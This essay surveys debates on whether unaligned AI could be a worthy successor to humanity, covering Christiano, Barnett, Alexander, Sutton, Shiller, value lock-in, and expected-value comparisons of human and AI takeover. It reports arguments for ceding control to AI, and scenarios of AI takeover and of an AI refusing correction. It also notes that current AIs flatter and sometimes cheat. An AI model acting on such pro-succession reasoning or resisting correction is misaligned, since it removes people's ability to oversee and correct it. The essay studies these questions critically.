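Some of Christiano's colleagues think no unaligned AI would be a good successor. As a counterexample, he describes a way of making AI that he admits is wildly impractical. Programmers simulate the Earth, and keep restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. Then they show its members the real world and give them control of it. These beings are AIs, since they live in a computer, but nobody has trained them to want what humans want. They might think a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us.

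Christiano appeals to the golden rule to explain why anyone would do this. He wants to help people who can offer nothing in return because he would want the same in their place, and he feels much the same about aliens. We have power over an AI species only because we got here first. If trying to align AI carries a serious risk of extinction, a good citizen of the universe might let the other species have the planet rather than take that risk.

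If every civilisation reasoned this way, each would give up its own planet, and beings like its own members would receive one from somebody else's simulation. Nobody would have to risk extinction. But ungenerous civilisations could keep their own planets and still receive new ones. Suppose that 100 civilisations each face a 10% risk of extinction if they try to align AI. Half of them are generous, and simulations produce generous and ungenerous species equally often. On average, the planets end up like this:

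| What the 50 generous civilisations do | Planets held by generous species | Planets held by ungenerous species | Empty planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to align AI | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Hand over to any species that evolves | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to generous species | 50 | 45 | 5 |

A species that gives planets to just anyone loses nearly half of what it would otherwise have held. Christiano would therefore release a simulated species only if tests showed that it would make the same offer to others and test them in the same way. If one species in ten passed, the programmers would need about ten simulations to find one.

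Christiano adds a reason that might persuade even a selfish civilisation to be generous. We can't be sure that we aren't in such a simulation, with somebody watching to see whether we are kind. If we are in one, we would get out by being generous. This works only if the watchers can tell real generosity from pretence. One reader doubted that anybody could predict an alien society that well, because its decisions would depend partly on simulations it ran itself, and we wouldn't have the computing power to run all of those too. Christiano thought we could show the society's members a mocked-up result and watch what they decided.

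The simulated species might find it hard to forgive us for how we created it. Rerunning evolution would mean hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and eating one another, and if those animals could feel, the programmers would be responsible for their suffering. Restarting the simulation would also wipe out a world each time. More ordinary ways of making AI raise a similar problem. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity.

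### Is such a successor only aligned by luck?

Another reader objected that Christiano had changed the question he set out to answer. The reader argued that we would hand the universe to the simulated species only because we expected it to be friendly, which would make it aligned. The AI that Christiano calls unaligned would then be morally valuable exactly when it was in fact aligned.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "unaligned". The simulated species has never heard of us and isn't trying to do what we want, so it is unaligned by Christiano's definition, however kind it is. A bookkeeper who secretly sends his employer's profits to famine relief is unaligned with his employer in the same sense.

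We can't approve of a successor that has nothing in common with us. We can be glad that other beings enjoy pleasures we wouldn't enjoy, or love people we don't love, but hardly anyone would be glad to see a civilisation achieve its aim of suffering as much as possible. We judge a stranger's values by our own standards, so a good successor must share some fairly general values with us.

Still, "luck" seems to me the wrong word for the resemblance in Christiano's example. Two countries may both have laws against murder without copying each other, because people in both have similar reasons to want such laws. A species that evolved in groups and raised helpless young would likewise have reasons to develop something like loyalty and affection, so we would have grounds to expect some overlap before running any tests.

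It is harder to say how much of our history the species would have to share. Christiano asks whether its future would be worth less if the simulated planets were 10% smaller than real ones, or if the programmers had nudged evolution along. He suspects such details wouldn't matter much, but says he has no strong intuitions. An AI trained on human writing is a different case, because it learns from the records of people who had childhoods, friends and rivals, but it has had none of these itself.

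The thought experiment therefore gives a reason to think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, but no reason to think that companies are likely to build one of them. Christiano would much prefer an aligned AI, even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably good. People with an aligned AI could keep thinking about what they wanted, and could still hand over control later. He regards a good unaligned successor as a "Plan B" in case alignment turns out to be too difficult.

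### Would an aligned future contain more happiness?

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett makes a bolder claim about the AIs that companies probably will build. By the standard of total utilitarianism, he thinks, a future run by unaligned AIs isn't clearly worse than one run by aligned AIs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Total utilitarianism counts everyone's well-being equally, whether they are humans or AIs.
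2. Unaligned AIs will probably be conscious, and will get satisfaction from achieving their aims.
3. Most humans aren't utilitarians, so AIs that did what humans wanted wouldn't try to create as much well-being as possible.
4. We therefore have no strong reason to expect more well-being in the aligned future.

To support the second premise, Barnett points out that a creature can enjoy reaching a goal that looks pointless. He sees little moral difference between a man's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip. A civilisation of conscious AIs that make paperclips could be full of contented minds.

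He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness evolved at least twice, in quite different nervous systems. Most leading theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a machine could imitate, rather than by anything peculiar to living cells.

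To assess the third premise, Barnett looks at what people do. Apart from having children, humans mostly create conscious creatures to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. They like to leave forests alone, whereas a utilitarian might prefer to cover the land with computers running happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

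He supports aligning AI because it would clearly be good for people who are alive now. But he disputes the assumption that a universe without humans would have hardly more value than an empty one.

### By-products and deliberate aims

Barnett's critics in the discussion mostly accept that AIs might be conscious, but they think he is wrong about where value would come from. One expects nearly all future value to come from people or AIs who are trying to create it, and hardly any from minds that happen to feel something while doing other work.

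This depends on how much more well-being a computer produces when it is used to create good lives than when well-being is a by-product. Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its computers for ordinary business and 1% to create the best lives it can, and each business computer produces one unit of well-being as a by-product. If each of the other computers produces 1,000 units, the 1% accounts for about 91% of the well-being. If each produces only 10, the 1% accounts for about 9%. The critic expects the ratio to be very large, because minds designed to have wonderful lives should do far better than minds designed to manage warehouses. If so, whether anybody sets out to create good lives matters much more than whether the minds managing warehouses are conscious.

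The same critic thinks this favours humans. If long reflection led a tenth of them to care about creating good lives, while the rest competed for status, the status seekers would bid for land on Earth and the best-looking stars. They might have little interest in computing power, so the altruists could buy most of it cheaply.

Barnett replies that selfish happiness counts too. A utilitarian should value an intensely happy experience that an AI gives itself as much as the same experience given to somebody else out of kindness. The critic answers that selfish beings have no reason to create more beings, and that about ten billion humans can use only so much happiness. Barnett thinks this may count against alignment, because an aligned future might contain relatively few very rich humans, while an unaligned one might contain a vast number of AIs on modest incomes.

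This would help his case only if those AIs wanted pleasant experiences. In a reply to a reader, Christiano doubted that we would get much value from an AI that wanted something else and created conscious beings only incidentally, since nobody would be trying to make their lives good. Barnett's critic expects AIs trained by current methods to want particular results in the world, not good experiences for themselves.

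By-products can also be bad. An AI might spend most of its time working, and fear or stress could be useful in a worker. A powerful AI with no concern for suffering might build subordinate minds that felt pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. In the example, a by-product of −1 from each business computer would subtract 99 units from the total. If nobody were trying to create good lives, the result would be worse than an empty universe.

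Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an unaligned AI. Barnett means the AIs that companies would build if specialists stopped doing alignment research. Engineers would still train these on human writing and reward them for behaving well, so he expects them to share many of our moral ideas. Another critic replied that this sounded like a world where alignment had been fairly successful. Barnett imagines something like today's chatbots with aims of their own, while a critic may imagine a much stranger mind, so both could be right about the AI they imagine.

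I think Barnett shows that a total utilitarian can't dismiss every AI civilisation as worthless. He doesn't show that a human future and an AI future would be about equally good, because being unsure which is better doesn't make them equal. We know that some humans care about creating good lives for their own sake, but we don't yet know whether future AIs would.

### What a successor would need

At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Larry Page, a founder of Google, accused him of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Scott Alexander tells this story in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) and says he could take either side, depending on what the digital life was like.

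Alexander would side with Page if the future belonged to AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams, who settled the galaxy, remembered humans fondly, quarrelled about politics and made art that was beautiful in its own way, even if we couldn't follow it. He would side with Musk if an unconscious paperclip maximiser killed everyone and erased human history because the records contained useful atoms. He expects something in between, and lists features that would make him more willing to accept such a future.

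The first is consciousness. To Alexander, losing it forever would feel like a serious loss, and maybe a total one. That would be the world Bostrom feared in 2004, rich but with nobody to enjoy it. If every other good depends on consciousness, no amount of machinery could make up for its absence.

It would be hard to tell whether we were heading for that world, because a system trained on human writing will talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any. Researchers can instead look inside a system for structures that matter according to theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, one of those Barnett mentions, the mind contains many specialised processes that work outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes it available to all of them. For example, a driver may steer for miles while thinking about dinner, but when a child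 runs into the road, the sight immediately takes over her attention, memory and movements.

A language model could have something like the brain's workspace. Researchers might find that a small amount of information at a time reached a shared part of the network, that many other parts used it, and that blocking it impaired the model's reasoning but not its routine answers. This would weaken the claim that such models have nothing in common with conscious brains. How much it should change our minds depends on how much we trust the theory. Someone who gives the theory a 30% chance of being right, and thinks the model has a 5% chance of being conscious if the theory is wrong, should put the overall chance at about 34%. Even if the theory is right about humans, a workspace may matter only together with something else that brains have. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked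 to brain waves, which existing AIs lack.

A conscious mind might also feel nothing good or bad. One of Barnett's critics points out that a child who burns her hand feels the pain and learns from it in the same brain. When developers train a language model, a separate procedure adjusts the weights, and the model never receives the reward as something it could experience. Perhaps pleasure and pain evolved to solve a problem that AI designers don't have. The critic put the chance of something like this at about 20%, and called the number very made up.

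Alexander would also be happier with successors that were clearly separate individuals. Companies run millions of copies of the same model, but many copies working together might be more like a hive than a nation. This matters because friendship, love and argument all need more than one party. It also makes the inhabitants hard to count. People disagree about whether a thousand identical copies having the same happy thought is a thousand times as good as one copy having it.

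Almost any goal would make an AI curious about some things, and even a paperclip maximiser will study physics, but it may not develop an interest in art or philosophy. Alexander suspects that music is largely an accident of the way human brains are built, and that much art comes from the desire to impress other people. An AI designed ruthlessly for one purpose might lose any such interests it had. The loss would matter less to someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing worth having.

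Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI, so that the successor would be partly us. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default, since people haven't merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even where surgeons could have managed it. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, a strong human player working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that by the time anyone can merge a brain with an AI, the human part will be a handicap.

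Even if an AI civilisation had everything on his list, he would still object if it replaced us by force. He imagines a fleet of aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth. They are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are. He bets that even Page would want to stop them, and he doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. In his view, if the aliens are willing to kill us for our planet, they aren't as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

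### It will happen, so should we welcome it?

Sutton thinks that succession is coming whatever anyone puts on a list. In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he gives the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
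4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably take over. Patel accepts all four steps, but I am less sure of the first and last than either of them is. Countries with no common government agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely did so. AI is much more profitable and much harder to give up, so this may be a poor guide, but it shows that humans can refrain from something without a world government.

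As for the last step of Sutton's argument, the cleverest humans rarely run countries, although humans as a whole have far more power than chimpanzees, and a superintelligence may be further above us than we are above chimpanzees. But an AI that gains resources might use them for somebody else, just as a guard hired by parents uses his strength to protect their children. Aligned AIs could manage nearly everything while humans still chose the goals. Sutton's argument therefore also needs the premise that AIs will use their power for their own purposes.

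None of this bears on whether succession would be good, and Sutton himself says that the possibilities include bad outcomes. Yet in *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, he presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach and quickly concludes that we should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a sensible response even to something bad that we can't avoid, but pride and a sense of adventure make sense only if the thing is good.

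He has separate reasons for thinking that it is. Humans have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a great success. He also divides the history of the universe into four great stages. The first three were dust, stars and life, and in the fourth, intelligent beings design other intelligent beings. Until now, parents have made children without understanding how their minds work, but we will understand the minds we design and be able to improve them.

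But a later stage isn't necessarily a better one. After the stars burn out, the latest stage will be a universe of cold cinders. Today's developers also don't understand the minds they make, since nobody can read a model's aims from its billions of weights. Sutton could answer that he doesn't mean today's models, because he regards large language models as a dead end and expects future AIs to learn mainly from their own experience. If he is right, Barnett's case is weaker, since Barnett expects AIs to have recognisable values largely because they are trained on human writing.

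Sutton says we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers who should horrify us. Patel replies that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and we would still be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton says that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. Patel responds that a Russian fed up with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

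Sutton's most appealing argument is for modesty. He thinks it is aggressive for one species on one planet to insist that the future go its way, and he would rather people worked on their own lives and families. Patel replies with the example of parents who teach their son to be honest and refuse to do harm, without planning for him to become president. Sutton doubts that there are values everyone can agree on, but he also says it is very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. That brings him close to Alexander. It also limits which AI successors he can welcome, because nothing in his four steps makes it likely that the most intelligent beings will seek people's consent.

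### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction to make room for artificial creatures (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017). He starts from a principle that many people accept, that if we can give future generations a much better world by making a comparatively small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He then supposes that we will be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose. We could make them happier and kinder than any human, and they could use the planet's resources to live better lives than our descendants would.

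An AI civilisation could succeed humanity without anybody being killed. People could stop having children, and the last generation could live out its days in comfort. Someone who believes that we don't harm people by not creating them can't object on behalf of the humans who would never be born.

However, the argument depends mostly on the assumption about traits. To create minds with exactly the character we want, we would need to have solved the alignment problem and to know a great deal about consciousness. If we were even slightly wrong about whether the creatures could feel, we might replace billions of people with beings that feel nothing, and the people best placed to notice the mistake would be gone.

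The argument also assumes that space is scarce. If humans and artificial creatures have to share one planet, land used to feed humans is unavailable to creatures who might enjoy it more. But a civilisation able to design perfect minds could presumably reach other stars, and it would then lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans. Many people would also deny that humans would lose little by making way for a successor. Parents who want grandchildren, for example, would be giving up something they care about more than comfort.

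Sharing would bring its own difficulties. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers AIs that benefit far more than humans do from the same resources, which philosophers call utility monsters. Suppose a kilowatt-hour of electricity gives a digital mind a month of bliss but gives a human a few hot meals. A government that tried to help those who would benefit most might send nearly all its electricity to the digital minds. This could make the world better from an impartial point of view while harming ordinary human interests, even if it violated nobody's rights.

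The philosopher John Danaher wants humans to create artificial offspring without going extinct. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that creating beings with a mixture of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful. One of his reasons is the "collective afterlife", the continuation of human-like lives after we die. A woman may plant an oak whose shade she will never enjoy, but she might not bother if she thought nobody else would enjoy it either. Knowing that AIs could enjoy it would comfort her, but it would give her no reason to want humans to disappear.

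### Worthy by whose standard?

The best-known name for this idea, "worthy successor", comes from Daniel Faggella, who hosts a channel called The Trajectory. In *Joscha Bach*, the last of six interviews in his "Worthy Successor" series, Faggella describes the subject as the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The name implies a standard that some AIs would fail, so this view is already more careful than welcoming any successor. But beings might deserve to steer the future because they are wiser than we are, because they would enjoy it more, or because they would look after everyone else, and these reasons could favour different AIs.

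The idea has since moved beyond podcasts. Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes a meeting of AI researchers and transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their present limits. The attendees discussed building an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. Samuel contrasts them with humanists, who see AI as a tool to help humans flourish.

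Barnett would side with the people at the symposium on one point, since he thinks that wanting to preserve the human species, over and above the people in it, is speciesist, and that this is a decent reason to reject it. A reader of the essay *Alignment and succession* poses a related dilemma for anyone who rules out every kind of succession. If humans should stay in charge merely because they are here now, the argument amounts to "might makes right", and a stronger AI could use it against us. If there is some other standard of value, we might discover that AIs meet it better than we do. The reader thinks many versions of succession would obviously be bad, but that it is too early to reject them all.

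The dilemma leaves out loyalty, a kind of value that most people rely on every day. A father wouldn't swap his daughter for a cleverer and happier girl, even though he can admit that other children matter just as much as she does. People may care about humanity in the same way, as something they belong to, without claiming that humans are the best beings there could be. This loyalty allows us to decline to be replaced by something better, but it wouldn't excuse enslaving conscious AIs, just as it wouldn't excuse the father if he robbed other families for his daughter's sake.

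Belief in a worthy successor is also appealing for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Engineers who love their work but suspect that it may end badly for humans can stop, live with the fear, or come to see replacement as a noble achievement. The last is by far the most comfortable. Engineers who adopt this view may still be right, but their arguments deserve stricter scrutiny because they build the systems.

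Consent has a role in Faggella's, Sutton's and Alexander's arguments, but none of them explains how eight billion people would give it. Enthusiasts at a symposium can consent only for themselves. Similarly, a woman who gives her own house to charity is generous, but if she owns it with her sisters, she needs their consent first.

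## What does each answer imply for the long-run future?

On some moral views, nearly everyone with a stake in what AI systems will want hasn't been born yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, or about 10³⁸ if people could live as computer simulations. These figures are rough, but even if the lower one is a trillion times too high, the supercluster could hold more than ten times Earth's current population of eight billion.

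Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though each second of delay loses over ten trillion potential lives by the lower estimate. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If we could use the stars for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would waste 1% of that time. A 1% risk of never arriving wastes just as much on average, so removing that risk would be worth a delay of ten million years.

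In this argument, a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. Someone who valued each year's well-being 0.1% less than the previous year's would accept a delay of only about ten years for the same reduction in risk. The argument also assumes that failure would mean losing everything. But unlike an asteroid, an AI system that killed us could settle the galaxies itself, and the loss would then depend on what it did with them.

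### Could values last for a million years?

The values of the first very powerful AI systems, or of their owners, will matter in the distant future only if they last. No human regime has lasted that long, and Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich fell after 12 years. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make it feasible to lock in the values that govern civilisation, so that they could no longer be changed.

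A regime would first have to preserve its values exactly. It could store them as complete AI minds and consult these on how the founders' principles applied to new cases. It could also keep many copies. If each of 11 copies had a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year, and the copies failed independently, the chance that most of them failed in the same year would be about one in two billion. The regime could then repair the damaged copies from the good ones.

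It would also need officials who stayed loyal. Human officials have ambitions of their own and eventually die, but a regime could test AI officials in simulated crises and regularly restore them to their original state. Finally, it would have to prevent rebellion and invasion. If it already dominated the world, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons or forming a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues think that only an alien civilisation, the end of usable resources or some upheaval in the universe would then be likely to dislodge it.

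The loyalty of the officials is the least certain part. Finnveden and colleagues admit that AI systems might store their values as humans seem to, as a mix of habits and intuitions that new experiences can change. Current models look rather like this, since their preferences vary with the task. A regime could reduce the risk of its officials' values shifting by forbidding philosophy and new technology, so a stagnant tyranny might be easier to preserve than a society that kept learning.

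Finnveden and colleagues mainly claim that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely. But if civilisation had even a 0.1% chance of locking in its values each year, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years, and would almost certainly do so within 10,000. Lock-in could be good if it protected a few basic rights, or a fair way of changing everything else.

### What happens to people, and to everything else

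An AI takeover could kill everyone or leave people comfortable, and in either case AI systems could go on to build a civilisation. So it helps to consider what happens to people alive today separately from what happens to the rest of the universe.

| Outcome | People now alive | The rest of the universe |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction without a successor | Die | Probably stays empty |
| Extinction with an AI successor | Die | Depends on the AIs' values |
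| Survival without control | Live, perhaps very well | Depends on the AIs' values |
| Human control | Live as other humans allow | Depends on the values of the humans in charge |

Humans could survive without control after a sudden takeover, or after gradually losing influence, which might happen even if AIs respected their property. A total utilitarian would care little whether a successor spares the few billion humans on Earth, because almost all the well-being will be elsewhere. Most people would care more about whether those humans are spared than about anything else in the table.

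How bad AI control would be depends on what humans would actually do with the universe instead. A paperclip maximiser looks terrible compared with almost any human government, but an AI with mixed motives may look worse than it is if we compare it with an ideal government that has never existed.

### Would rich humans use the universe well?

Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and points out that American households devote only about 3% of their spending to gifts and charity.

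One reply is that people soon run out of selfish things to buy. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

ln(s) + a/10,000,000

where s is the number of pounds she spends on herself each year and a is the number she gives to good causes. An extra pound spent on herself adds 1/s, which shrinks as she spends more, while an extra pound given away always adds one ten-millionth. She will therefore give nothing until she is spending £10 million a year on herself, and will then give away everything above that. With an income of £10 billion, she would give away 99.9% of it, although her concern for others would be no stronger than when she gave nothing.

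Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that this would probably raise the share of wealth that goes to altruistic causes, but doubts that it would make most spending altruistic. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that would earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also keep growing. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own more galaxies than a rival. The ideals that people spend money on may also be bad.

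### Would they agree on what to aim for?

Even generous people would have to know what to aim for. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still miss most of what it could have achieved. He and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" that would delight most of us, in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, nature has recovered and hardly anyone suffers.

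They argue that such a future could still have a serious flaw that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. The inhabitants might leave nearly every galaxy unused, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or own digital minds whose lives were bearable but far worse than they could have been. Which of these count as flaws depends on one's moral view. Some environmentalists, for example, would see settling the galaxies as the catastrophe. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the maximum value as barren, since it could be much like our world without the pain.

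People might settle such questions by thinking for longer, with AI advisers to correct their mistakes. Forethought doubts this would work, because much of today's agreement concerns things like health and money, which are useful whatever one ultimately wants. People who agree now may diverge as they reflect further, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. Even two utilitarians might define pleasure differently, and correcting their factual mistakes might not resolve the disagreement.

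If there are moral truths, advisers might find them, but people might not want to follow them. For example, a man may suspect that a million years of reflection would convince him to treat his wife's interests as no more important than a stranger's, but he will probably still favor her.

But people who disagree can often trade. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a few were total utilitarians, the majority could keep the Milky Way and let the utilitarians have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well if two groups both want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes. One group might also threaten to create suffering unless another gave it what it wanted. Taking all this into account, MacAskill estimates that if we survive, the future will be worth about 5–10% of the best possible one. His earlier estimate was below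 1%.

Human values may therefore not lead to a single future, which supports Carlsmith's point that the argument for fearing slightly different values applies to humans as well as AIs. Trade reduces the worry in both cases, but only if several parties have power.

### Takeover by a person or by a machine

An aligned AI could help one person seize control of the world, since it would do what that person wanted. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares this with a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves. He leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, though he calls the essay a rough research note.

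His main reason is that selfishness and cruelty often benefited our ancestors and sometimes still benefit us, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good conduct and can watch them far more closely than a society can watch its members. But he recognises that we shouldn't compare an average AI with an average person, because those that seize power won't be average.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 AIs that companies might build have decent values and the other ten have strange values. The decent AIs would produce a future worth 0.6 of the best possible, and the strange ones would produce a future worth nothing. The average value across all 100 is 0.54. If 1% of the decent AIs and half of the strange ones would take over given the chance, strange AIs would carry out about 85% of takeovers, and the average future after a takeover would be worth only 0.09.

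Davidson replies that whether an AI takes over depends more on whether it accepts limits on its power than on its final goals. An AI that cares about people could seize power to help them. If a fifth of the decent AIs would do this, the average future after a takeover would be worth 0.47.

People who seize power are more likely than most to be self-obsessed and callous. Some may enjoy cruelty or want revenge, and an AI with strange aims would have no reason to want either. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer stupid mistakes, though a dictator who took AI advice could avoid them too. A secure dictator with unlimited wealth might have less reason to mistreat anyone.

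Davidson's argument is weakest where it relies on today's AI systems. He describes them as "really nice and ethical", but tests show that they also flatter and sometimes cheat. He expects developers to do much more of their training on automated tasks in future, which might teach a system to value steady progress and efficient use of resources. A universe run by a system that valued only those things could be almost worthless to us. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people there had already concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

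### Working out the stakes

The benefit of preventing some AI takeovers depends on the difference between the two futures:

gain = reduction in risk × (value of a human-guided future − value of the future after an AI takeover)

Let the best possible future be worth 1 and a human-guided one 0.5. Suppose that alignment research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 15%. If the future after a takeover is worth nothing, the gain is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025. If it is worth 0.4, the gain is 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 0.005. The research is worth doing in both cases, but the gain is five times as large in the first.

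Alignment research might also make it easier for a dictator to use AI. Suppose four of the five percentage points go to ordinary human government and one goes to a dictator whose future is worth 0.1. If an AI future is worth nothing, the gain falls by 16 percent, from 0.025 to 0.021. If an AI future is worth 0.4, the gain falls by 80 percent, from 0.005 to 0.001.

The value of 0.5 for a human-guided future is high by MacAskill's standards. If it were 0.075, the middle of his range, an AI future worth 0.4 would be much better than a human one, and preventing takeovers would do harm. But 0.075 and 0.4 are hard to defend together, because if good futures are so rare that humans would probably fail to reach one, an AI that wasn't aiming for one would probably fail too.

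Low expectations of humans also make it more valuable to improve what humans do. In MacAskill's example, we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 10% of the best possible if we do. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible future. Making the future perfect if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. However, nobody knows how to make the future perfect, and MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably harder than preventing catastrophe, so he rates the two as roughly equal in value. He also counts a takeover by misaligned AI as worth about nothing, which Barnett disputes.

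### Giving extra weight to people now alive

So far, the calculation has ignored who gets the benefits. Suppose that people now alive score 1 if humans keep control and they live well, and 0 if a takeover kills them. Preventing five takeovers in every hundred then gains them 0.05, whatever the AIs would have done with the galaxies. Here is the overall gain for people who give different weights to those now alive and to the long-run future:

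| What an AI takeover would bring | Long-run future only | Half weight to each | People now alive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, AI future worth 0 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| Everyone dies, AI future worth 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.0275 | 0.05 |
| People live half as well, AI future worth 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.025 |

If half the weight goes to people now alive, a deadly AI takeover is still well worth preventing, even if the AIs would go on to build something good. A five-percentage-point cut in the risk of a disaster that would kill eight billion people saves 400 million lives on average, before counting any value in distant galaxies. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* likewise observes that standard cost-benefit reasoning might justify a focus on the largest risks from AI.

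But concern for people now alive makes the case against delay much stronger. Suppose that advanced AI, if it went well, would end death from disease and old age as soon as it arrived. Without delay, the risk of takeover is 20%, so each person now alive has an 80% chance of benefiting. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. If delay cuts the risk to 15%, about 84% of people can expect to benefit after a one-year delay, but fewer than 79% after ten years. Someone who cared only about people now alive would accept a delay of up to about eight years. They might accept twice as long if AI would prevent only half of those deaths.

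Bostrom described this conflict in 2003. He argued that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to weigh the risk that those people will die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe will kill everybody, while a total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is may still disagree about whether to slow it down, and the delays they would accept may differ by a factor of millions.

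### What each view recommends

Someone who expects AI systems to have arbitrary aims, or thinks that small errors in the systems' values would ruin the future, should want much more alignment research, and should want developers to slow down if that research needs more time. On the figures above, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point raises the expected value of the future by 0.005 of the value of the best possible future.

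If law and trade can restrain AIs that don't share our values, governments should set up suitable courts, contracts and property rights before AIs are strong enough to ignore them. These institutions would mainly protect people on Earth, but the wider future would depend on who could claim other stars. This is why MacAskill's priorities include governing space. The first settlers might take nearly everything that anyone from Earth could ever reach.

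People who don't know which values are right have reason to keep options open. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society would face little risk of catastrophe, include many moral outlooks and make large decisions carefully. His proposals include slowing the fastest period of AI progress, preventing autocracy and making commitments that expire, such as a space treaty that countries must renegotiate after a fixed time. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he cautions that nobody has vetted these ideas deeply.

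Waiting to hand over control can be valuable. Suppose an AI successor is equally likely to produce a future worth 0.9 or 0, and a human-guided future is worth 0.5. Handing over now is worth 0.45 on average. If people first find out which kind of successor it is, they can hand over to a good one and otherwise stay in charge, which is worth 0.7 on average. The benefit disappears if a rival hands over first, or if whoever enforces the delay uses that power to lock in their own values.

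If some AI successors would be good and others worthless, researchers should try to find out which are which, including whether they would be conscious. Developers could also make AI systems more likely to be good successors, in case a takeover happens anyway. Davidson suggests training coding AIs in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes rewarding them for honesty and kindness as well as for working code.

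That kind of training might conflict with efforts to keep AIs obedient. MacAskill wants advanced AIs to accept correction and to have good values of their own. An AI with good values might refuse to help a dictator whom a purely obedient AI would help. But if developers got an AI's values slightly wrong, it might refuse to let them fix the mistake.
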